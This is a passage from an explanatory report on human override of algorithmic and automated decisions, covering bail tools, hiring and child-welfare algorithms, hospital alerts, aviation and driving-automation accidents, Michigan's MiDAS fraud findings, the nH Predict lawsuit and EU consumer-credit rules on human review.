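But the judges made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. No group in the trial had its cases decided by the tool alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results it could have had. The range was narrow enough to be useful, because the only unknown outcomes were those of people the tool would have released but the judge did not. If judges had always followed the tool, they would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. In the journal version, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report that replacing the judge with a large language model would also have led to worse decisions.

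This study and the one from the mid-Atlantic city made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Angelova and her co-authors held the release rate constant, so they measured only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 per cent of arrested people, while judges working without it demanded bail from 25 per cent. Most people would have behaved well if released, so a tool that recommends bail more readily will recommend it for more of these people, however well it ranks defendants. The judges' overrides may have helped mainly by correcting a cut-off that was too strict. The county could have gained some of the same benefit by loosening the cut-off.

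The tool also ranked people poorly. The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that people with high risk scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The recommendations did change decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crimes, the share released on a signature fell from 58 to 45 per cent when the judge saw the recommendation. Yet 28 per cent of all people whose judges saw recommendations committed new crimes, against 27 per cent of those whose judges did not. Time spent in jail and racial gaps did not change significantly either.

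Griffin and colleagues suggest a further reason. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would behave differently depending on whether they had to pay bail. If the recommendation changes 6 per cent of decisions, and 5 per cent of the people affected respond, it alters the behaviour of about 3 people in 1,000, too few for a trial of this size to detect. When a reviewer's decision would not change how someone behaves, it cannot prevent misconduct, but it can still spare that person a payment that achieves nothing.

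### Pressure on judges, and fading influence

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommendations to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

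Public scrutiny, by contrast, discourages overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. The additional detentions did not help the defendants, and they helped the public little because misconduct hardly changed.

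A new tool's influence can also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that risk scores in a large Texas county reduced detention before trial by 8.5 per cent, but the effect lasted no longer than two months. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a similar decline in Virginia, where Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores for sentencing. The review concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on judges and finds no sign of over-reliance.

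In Virginia, judges gave some defendants more lenient sentences than the tool advised, depending on their age, marital status and employment, but gave black defendants longer sentences. A departure is harder to call a mistake in sentencing than in bail, because a sentencing judge may also consider punishment and deterrence, which the score leaves out. But neither aim explains the racial difference if the cases are otherwise alike.

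### Hiring managers and recruiters

Employers can see how long new employees stay, and Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li used this measure in a 2018 paper on 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whom they liked. A manager made an exception by, for example, hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available.

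Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who made more exceptions to the test results hired people who left sooner on average. If they had made exceptions because they had information the test did not capture, their hires should have stayed at least as long. Angelova and colleagues read this finding as a sign that discretion may make hiring less accurate. The comparison covers all of each manager's hires, so some individual exceptions may have been good ones. The firms bore the cost of replacing people who left early, and applicants with high scores lost jobs they might have kept.

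Overrides can also change who gets considered for a job. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The portal's recruiters search a database of CVs and contact about 20 candidates for each vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates, which they can ignore. They skipped the list for 21,695 vacancies, or 37 per cent.

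The study measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means parity. At a ratio of 0.7, recruiters who contacted 10 in every 1,000 available men contacted 7 in every 1,000 available women.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio |
| --- | --- |
| AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
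| Recruiter skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiter used the list, then searched | 0.85 |
| Of these, candidates picked from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters' choices from the AI's list were more balanced than the AI's top recommendations, even though the portal hid candidates' names, photos and gender. Recruiters came closer to parity the more closely they looked at candidates. The ratio was 0.69 for candidates they only saw on screen and 0.81 for those they contacted without the AI. The AI may have learned its imbalance from years when recruiters could see names and photos.

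These recruiters did not copy the AI's bias as closely as the American participants in the University of Washington's laboratory experiment did. One difference is that the recruiters could search for other candidates, while the laboratory participants had to choose from five résumés.

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the AI together produced the most balanced lists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved on the AI, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use it for, partly by industry and difficulty. The AI's recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.70 across all vacancies, which implies about 0.68 where they skipped it. Most of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from differences in the kinds of jobs.

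The ratio also compares recruiters' choices with everyone in the database, qualified or not. A list of electricians will contain few women even if the recruiter treats every electrician equally. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, so the study can't show whether the more balanced lists led to better or fairer hiring. But vacancies with more balanced lists received slightly more positive replies, so candidates were no less interested.

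Unlike the judges, the recruiters differed little from one another, and differences between individuals explained only 2.7 per cent of the variation in gender balance. An employer with recruiters like these would gain more from changing the search system than from identifying the best of them.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers identify wrong recommendations without waiting to see what happened to the children. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, the worker has seen a risk score for the child, which an algorithm calculates from public records. For a time, the system computed some inputs incorrectly and displayed the wrong scores.

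Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In a 2020 paper, they reported that call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the fault, but they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so a score that was far too low or too high could conflict with that information.

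This is better evidence that workers can catch errors than a comparison of outcomes would be, because the correct score is known for every family, including those nobody investigated. But it covers only one kind of error, in which the score ignores a family's record. A bank officer with a payslip could catch a similar error if the bank's model read a customer's monthly income as annual. A worker who catches such errors may still miss a mistake in a properly calculated score, where nothing on file contradicts it.

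In a 2022 paper, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the algorithm had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it sent for investigation would have been 20 per cent. The workers reduced it to 9 per cent. In interviews, they said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's weaknesses. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the workers disagreed with the algorithm's scores about a third of the time.

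A smaller gap does not prove that the workers made fewer mistakes. They could have narrowed it by sparing Black families needless investigations or by leaving some children in danger. Both needless investigations and missed dangers do serious harm. The paper's results on accuracy were less clear-cut than those on disparity.

### Hospital alerts and alert fatigue

Hospital software warns doctors about drug allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations of medicines. Older systems follow fixed rules, and doctors override them by dismissing the warning. In a 2014 study of American outpatient clinics, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode about 53 per cent of drug alerts. Reviewers who read a sample of the patients' records judged only about half of these overrides appropriate.

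For a 2018 paper, Adrian Wong and colleagues examined 2,448 overridden alerts in intensive care. Two reviewers judged 82 per cent of the overrides appropriate. There were 16.5 drug injuries, or errors that could have caused injury, per 100 alerts after inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 after appropriate ones. On these figures, fewer than a fifth of the overrides preceded more than half of these events. The overrides may not have caused them all, since the patients were already very ill.

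Researchers can judge overrides without a comparison group by reading the records afterwards. But reviewers have more time than the doctor had, and they can't see everything she saw at the bedside. If she didn't write down why she dismissed a warning, they may count a good decision as a bad one.

Alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after too many false or unimportant ones, can also affect AI-based alerts. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients, but only about 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, and it missed two-thirds of all patients with sepsis.

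Suppose a nurse receives 100 such alerts, 12 of them correct. At first she checks each patient and dismisses only the 88 false alarms. Months later, she dismisses 98 of a similar 100 after a glance, including 10 of the 12 correct ones. Her override rate has risen only from 88 to 98 per cent, but her false-override rate has risen from zero to 83 per cent. A hospital that tracks only the override rate would hardly notice the change.

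Alert fatigue, like algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct advice, but for a different reason. The nurse may have no objection to the model and still lack the time to check 88 healthy patients. Training her to trust it would not help. The hospital would have to send fewer alerts or make them easier to check.

Doctors' departures from written guidelines raise the same question without software. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which Jason Abaluck and others found that measurable differences in how patients would respond to treatment did not justify most departures, and that many doctors did no better than chance. But they also cite Amy Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do. Some departures may therefore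 reflect knowledge that is missing from the guidelines.

### What makes an override useful

In these settings, reviewers did best when they could check the system against evidence it had not used, or had used wrongly. The call workers had the caller's account, and the recruiters could run their own searches. But extra evidence was not enough, because the weaker judges read the same kind of report as the stronger ones and still made worse decisions by reacting to the wrong parts of it. This is a reason to record which facts a loan officer relied on when she overrode the model, so the bank can later check whether they predicted repayment.

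As in lending, the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides help. The two groups of judges overrode equally often, with opposite results, and intensive-care doctors were usually right when they dismissed a warning. The managers who made more exceptions to the job test did worse, but a limit on overrides that suited those managers would be dangerous in a ward where most alerts are false.

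The bail records also suggest that an organisation should measure its reviewers individually. Overall, the judges made the algorithm's results worse, but a few improved them, which an average would have hidden. A bank that assigns applications to officers at random could use the same method, comparing each officer's results with the model's at the same approval rate and checking whether her results in one year predict those in the next. It would need many decisions per officer. Even with hundreds of cases for the typical judge, the researchers could estimate the share of judges who beat the algorithm more reliably than they could identify which ones did.

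## Accidents and wrongful decisions where override mattered

Court and hospital records cover thousands of overrides, but they rarely show what a reviewer could see or how long she had to decide. Accident investigators and courts reconstruct single cases in that detail, sometimes second by second. In six such cases, from aviation, roads, unemployment benefits and health insurance, human override failed, or allegedly failed, to prevent harm for five different reasons: the person had no power to override, did not know what the system was doing, had too little time, was under pressure to agree, or overrode a system that was right.

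### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system called MCAS, which followed a fixed rule and was not AI, had kept pushing the plane's nose down. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to lower the nose. According to the Associated Press article *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was sending false readings.

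The pilots had two ways to override MCAS. They could tilt the stabilizer back with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could then push the nose down again. They could also use two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moved the stabilizer. The investigators concluded that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction. In a presentation to the victims' families, which The Jakarta Post (2019) obtained, they listed this lack of information among the causes, along with errors in the plane's design. The final report lists nine contributing factors, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that Boeing's part in the disaster would not have been enough to cause it without the other factors.

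Another crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the plane was adjusting its own stabilizer. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer motor, then turned it back on. The problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the motor off again. The override worked, but whether a crew found it in time depended partly on luck.

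Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its pilots had information that the Lion Air crews lacked because, as the NTSB points out, Boeing had described MCAS four months earlier to every airline flying the MAX. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with the fault, but had not required formal training.

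The first officer recognised the problem and called for the cutout switches, and the pilots used them. But on the MAX, these switches also disconnected the electric control that the pilots needed to raise the nose. The pilots were left with a hand-turned wheel, which gets harder to move as the plane flies faster, and they had not reduced the engines' thrust. AIN (2022), an aviation news service, reports the NTSB's view that the plane would have stayed controllable if the crew had reduced thrust and used the electric control properly.

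Ethiopian investigators disagreed and named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, and the American and French agencies took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. Each side had a national interest, since the airline is Ethiopian and the manufacturer American. Their findings are compatible, because MCAS could have started the dive even if a different response would have ended it. But a procedure that can save the plane is a weak safeguard if ordinary crews often fail to complete it, and only one of these three crews succeeded.

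### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, after pilots went against a correct instruction from an automatic system. All 71 people on both planes died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both planes carried a collision warning system called TCAS, which also follows fixed rules rather than learning from data. When two planes are on course to collide, their TCAS units exchange signals and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots make the final decision on whether to follow these instructions.

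That night, TCAS commanded the Tupolev's crew to climb at about the same time as the air traffic controller told them to descend, according to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website. They had less than a minute. In the BFU timeline of the cockpit conversation, one crew member pointed out that the system was commanding a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They descended, and so did the Boeing's crew, who were obeying their own TCAS. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS commanded its crew to climb faster.

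The Tupolev's pilots had no quick way to tell whether the controller's instruction or the TCAS command was right. A controller with radar normally has a better view of the traffic than any pilot, but this controller could not see what TCAS had told either plane. Each TCAS command was safe only if the other crew obeyed theirs, so when the Tupolev's crew overrode their command, they made the other crew's command dangerous. Lending has no close equivalent, because approving one applicant against a model's advice hardly affects whether the model is right about the next applicant.

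The BFU criticised the Tupolev's pilots, but it mostly criticised Skyguide, the Swiss company that controlled the airspace, for failings in training and safety management. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that the BFU found the international rules on responding to collision warnings ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The crew's fatal override therefore did not obviously break the rules.

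### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The system was AI in the modern sense, since it had to recognise objects in the road and predict where they would go. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for overriding it and could take over at any time, but she was looking elsewhere, unlike the pilots at Überlingen, who were watching for the other plane.

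The NTSB reconstructed the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Time before impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
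| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer left |
| Impact | The car is travelling at 39 mph |

With 1.2 seconds left before the crash (a figure from Smart Cities Dive), the situation was beyond what Uber's braking system could handle. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator instead. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

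The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), so it was roughly 110 metres away when the system first detected Herzberg. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard on a dry road can typically stop from that speed in about 60 metres. In the dark, a person might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The actual operator looked up when the car was less than 20 metres from Herzberg.

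The operator was on her second lap of an established test route, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. She had spent much of the trip glancing at her phone. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and it described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also found that Uber had done too little to assess risks, oversee its operators or counter complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had reduced its test crews from two people to one, according to Streetsblog USA, citing Bloomberg.

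The operator could stop the car but was the only remaining safeguard against a collision, in a job that makes it hard to stay attentive. Elish's "moral crumple zone" only partly fits this case, because the operator had a real chance to prevent the crash.

### Hands-free driving in San Antonio

Owners of partly automated cars do the same supervision that a test operator does as her job, but they are unpaid and largely untrained. Ford's BlueCruise steers, accelerates and brakes on certain motorways while the driver keeps her hands off the wheel, but she must watch the road and be ready to take over. Its software has to recognise other vehicles from camera and radar data, so it is more like Uber's AI than like MCAS, though fixed rules also govern much of what it does.

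At 9.48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the Honda's driver died. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the NTSB found that neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered.

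The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, on a lit road. He told investigators he had been looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The car twice warned him to watch the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked ahead three times, for a total of 0.4 to 1 second, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. The driver of a car ahead had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

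BlueCruise failed to keep his attention partly because of how it measured distraction. It warned a driver only after he had looked away continuously for five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance back for 0.2, keeping his eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time without a warning. During the final five seconds, the car's software classed this driver as attentive.

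Ford had also designed the car's cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph (105 km/h), because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and cause unnecessary braking. In signal detection terms, Ford had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and relied on the driver to respond to the hazards the system missed. The owner's manual contained general warnings but did not mention this rule. The emergency brake, a separate system, needed more certainty to activate than Ford would expect its sensors to have in these conditions. The NTSB found that the driver understood the system's limitations in general, and it attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation.

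Rare hazards are also harder to notice. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people briefly watched driving scenes. Only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and people missed 57 per cent of the sudden, obvious ones. Reviewers who rarely see errors may catch a smaller share of them than the physicians did in the ChatGPT trial.

The same report covers a second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia a week later, which killed two people. The driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. At that speed she had at most about five seconds to see the stopped cars, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. The NTSB found that the monitoring system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it. It listed Ford's failure to limit the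 speed of its automated driving among the contributing factors.

Courts can divide responsibility for such crashes more explicitly than safety investigators do. In 2019, a Model S with Tesla's Autopilot system drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph, killing a young woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a Miami jury awarded $243 million against Tesla over the crash. The jury found the company 33 per cent responsible, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's appeal in $243 million Autopilot fatality case*, and $200 million of the award was punitive. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

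Tesla's appeal is pending. The company blames the driver's recklessness rather than any defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence that the driver had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). If they are right, a company can make a driver less ready to override a car by overstating what it can do.

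### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to decide fraud cases without human review, according to Government Technology. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reports that the agency had also laid off hundreds of employees who used to investigate fraud.

MiDAS compared records from employers and claimants and flagged mismatches. Its exact workings are not public, but the known errors look more like the product of crude rules than of AI. Claimants could get a finding overridden only by requesting a review. They had 10 days to answer the agency's questionnaires, which many never saw, and then 30 days to appeal against the fraud finding before the state began collecting. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly claiming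 $1,000 could owe $5,000 in all.

One common error came from averaging quarterly wages across weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income when she claims benefits. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. A system that spreads this evenly credits her with about $460 in every week, including those she was out of work, and treats her claims as false. An agency employee who asked for her payslips could have found the mistake. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) figures, averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72 per cent of reversals in cases with some staff involvement.

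Northern Express describes a similar mismatch. A claimant named Martin had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks, and she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and MiDAS classified the differences as fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case, and she did not learn the details of the accusation until near the end.

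Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a first review of fully automatic cases found an error rate of 93 per cent. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) gives the final totals, which cover people who had been penalised and had not appealed.

| Fraud findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
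| Fully automatic, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automatic, later count | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| All cases in the completed review, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

Fraud findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as automatic ones, but this difference doesn't show how many errors staff caught. The agency did not assign cases at random, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click. The figures also leave out everyone staff cleared, because the state reviewed only fraud findings.

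Suppose MiDAS flagged 1,000 people, of whom 850 had done nothing wrong. If staff cleared 714 of those 850 and none of the real fraudsters, they would have caught 84 per cent of the false flags, yet 136 of the remaining 286 findings, or about 47.5 per cent, would still be wrong. But if only 47.5 per cent of the flags that reached staff were wrong, employees who approved every flag and caught no errors would produce the same figure. The figure does show that people took part in thousands of wrongful findings and that adding a person to the process did not make the result reliable.

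The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It promised refunds of more than $20.8 million in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Refunds do not make up for the months a family went without the money.

### nH Predict and the end of rehabilitation care

In Michigan, the state reviewed the decisions and published the error rates. No court has yet decided what happened at UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer. Its subsidiary naviHealth built a predictive model called nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need care in a nursing facility or at home.

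Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims* reports that, according to the complaint, the company told employees to follow the predictions closely and disciplined or dismissed those who did not, even when a patient needed more care. Employees also allegedly could not show the tool's reports to patients or their doctors.

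The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The complaint alleges that the insurer declared him safe to go home about two and a half weeks into his physical therapy, although a therapist's notes described his muscles as paralysed and weak. The insurer rejected his appeal. His family paid about $150,000 for him to stay in the facility until he died a year later.

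The company denies the central claim. UnitedHealthcare, its insurance business, says that medical directors make all coverage decisions and that staff use the tool to plan a patient's care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that employees risked their jobs if they disagreed with the tool.

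*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for an override. If it applied to an average across patients, an employee could extend one stay only by shortening others. Either way, employees had a reason to agree with the tool whether or not it was right. No court has tested this evidence.

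#### Why the "90 per cent error rate" is not an error rate

The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, because patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time. But only about 0.2 per cent of patients allegedly appealed, or 20 of every 10,000 whom the insurer refused. About 18 of those 20 would have won, and nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong. If patients appeal mainly when they have a strong case, the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent. If the sickest patients are the least able to appeal, the refusals they didn't appeal might be wrong just as often.

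HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that federal investigators found a reversal rate of 97 per cent for appealed refusals of nursing care that naviHealth had processed. That figure supports the claim that appeals usually succeeded, but it has the same gap. The reversals also raise a question about the company's defence that medical directors made every decision. If they did, they refused care that the insurer later agreed to cover, though some appeals may have succeeded because patients supplied new documents.

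#### Where the case stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. He later clarified that these cover only breaches of promises in the insurance documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that customers paid premiums for a promised review of their claims and would not have paid as much if they had known nH Predict would replace it. The court may therefore decide whether the company kept its promise about who would review claims without deciding how accurate the tool is.

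In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed nH Predict to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence in support of a class action to 14 September. The company responded to the complaint again on 4 September, in UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on whether the case can proceed as a class action or whether anyone wrongly lost care because of nH Predict.

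### Five failures and their remedies

These cases involved different failures and led to different changes. Boeing redesigned MCAS to act only when two sensors agree, to act only once in response to a false reading, and never to push harder than pilots can counter with the control column. After Überlingen, the international rules changed to give TCAS instructions priority over the controller's, according to the pilots' website Code7700. Uber made the Volvo's own warning and braking systems available again while Uber's software was driving. The NTSB asked Ford to detect short distractions that add up over time.

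| Failure | Case | Change made or proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No power to override | Michigan's automatic findings | Trained staff make every fraud finding |
| No information | Lion Air 610 | Instructions for pilots, then a redesigned MCAS |
| Too little time | Tempe and San Antonio | Automatic braking as a backup; better monitoring of drivers |
| Pressure to agree | nH Predict (alleged) | None so far from the court |
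| The override was the error | Überlingen | Pilots must follow TCAS over the controller |

Most cases involve more than one failure. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS but had little time, and the switch that disabled it also disabled another control they needed. In Tempe and San Antonio, time was short only because the person had not been watching for most of it. An employer who reads "too little time" in a report might slow the process down, when the real problem is that nobody can stay attentive in that job for hours.

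The first four failures lower the catch rate, while the fifth is a false override, so a remedy for one kind can make the other worse. A rule that pilots must follow the automatic system would have saved the planes at Überlingen, but the same rule applied to MCAS would have prevented the one crew that recovered from doing so. The two systems differed in how often they were wrong when they acted and in whether a pilot could tell. TCAS had exchanged signals with the other plane and had more information than the crew. MCAS relied on one broken sensor, while the crew could see and feel that the plane was not climbing too steeply.

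Boeing and Uber told people to react better, but also made changes so that less depended on a person's reaction. Michigan instead put people back in charge. Whether that worked depends on what the trained staff now do differently from those who took part in the earlier wrongful findings.

### The overrides that nobody investigates

Investigators and lawyers document cases in which people died or lost money, but usually not those in which an override prevented the harm. For example, the crew that shut off MCAS is known today mainly because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

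Case reports therefore cannot measure a catch rate. Suppose drivers of one car model face 1,000 hazards that the car fails to handle, and they step in successfully 900 times. Drivers of another model face 110 such hazards and step in successfully 10 times. Each model has 100 crashes, and the two sets of crash reports might look identical, even though the catch rate is 90 per cent for the first group and about 9 per cent for the second.

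Harmful overrides are also unlikely to appear in the reports. If a driver takes over needlessly and hits a barrier at low speed, no federal agency will investigate. The Michigan and nH Predict cases contain almost nothing about wrongful approvals, because recipients don't sue over money they receive by mistake.

Hindsight also distorts case reports. An investigator who knows that the controller's instruction was fatal can see at once which command the Tupolev's crew should have followed. Experts with the same flight recordings from Ethiopian 302 still disagreed about how much to expect of the crew. Case reports are much more useful for learning how an override can fail than for estimating how often it does.

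The NTSB concluded that even the federal data on crashes involving driving automation are probably incomplete. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum that Ford employees monitor. The module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected had saved nothing about the crash. The NTSB recommended that regulators require cars to notify the manufacturer of a crash and to record when automation was on and which warnings it gave.

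Routine driving data could fill part of the gap. Ford already collects some from participating cars on roads approved for hands-free driving. Each second, it records whether BlueCruise is on, the car's speed and whether the driver has received a warning. A manufacturer could combine such records with information about the hazards ahead of the car to estimate how often drivers took over in time.

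## What the law requires of human review

A legal right to human review helps the couple on parental leave only if the reviewer can change the result, has time to read their file, and can get information the model did not have. The bank also has to measure its reviewers' catch rate and false-override rate before anyone can tell whether the reviews prevent harm. European and US rules often give reviewers authority and some information, but they rarely guarantee reviewers enough time or require anyone to measure these rates.

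### Consumer credit in the European Union

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can also give the lender their own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay that the assessment was automated and how to contest it.

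The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. An applicant whose yellow file went to a risk analyst can therefore use it too.

Because applicants must ask for this review, most requests will come from people who were refused credit. The directive addresses wrongful approvals separately. A lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. If the lender got the assessment wrong, it can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. These rules also limit low-side overrides. An officer can approve a rejected applicant whose employment contract shows that full pay resumes in four months, but can't approve someone out of sympathy alone.

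According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the directive has applied since 20 November 2026 and covers loans of up to €100,000, including many buy-now-pay-later products. It excludes mortgages, so the couple could use the right for a car loan but not for their home. If a bank rejects their mortgage application, a 2014 directive requires it only to tell them that it relied on automated processing.

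The right also depends on national law, because a directive requires member states to legislate, in this case by 20 November 2025. On 1 October 2026, the European Commission gave two months to act to 16 states that had not reported full compliance, according to Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026). They included Spain, France, the Netherlands, Poland and Ireland, but not Germany. Ireland has since introduced its own regulations. ECO's *Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo*, an opinion article about Portugal, explains that where a state has not legislated, a consumer can't invoke the directive directly against a private lender. Courts can only interpret existing national law in line with it.

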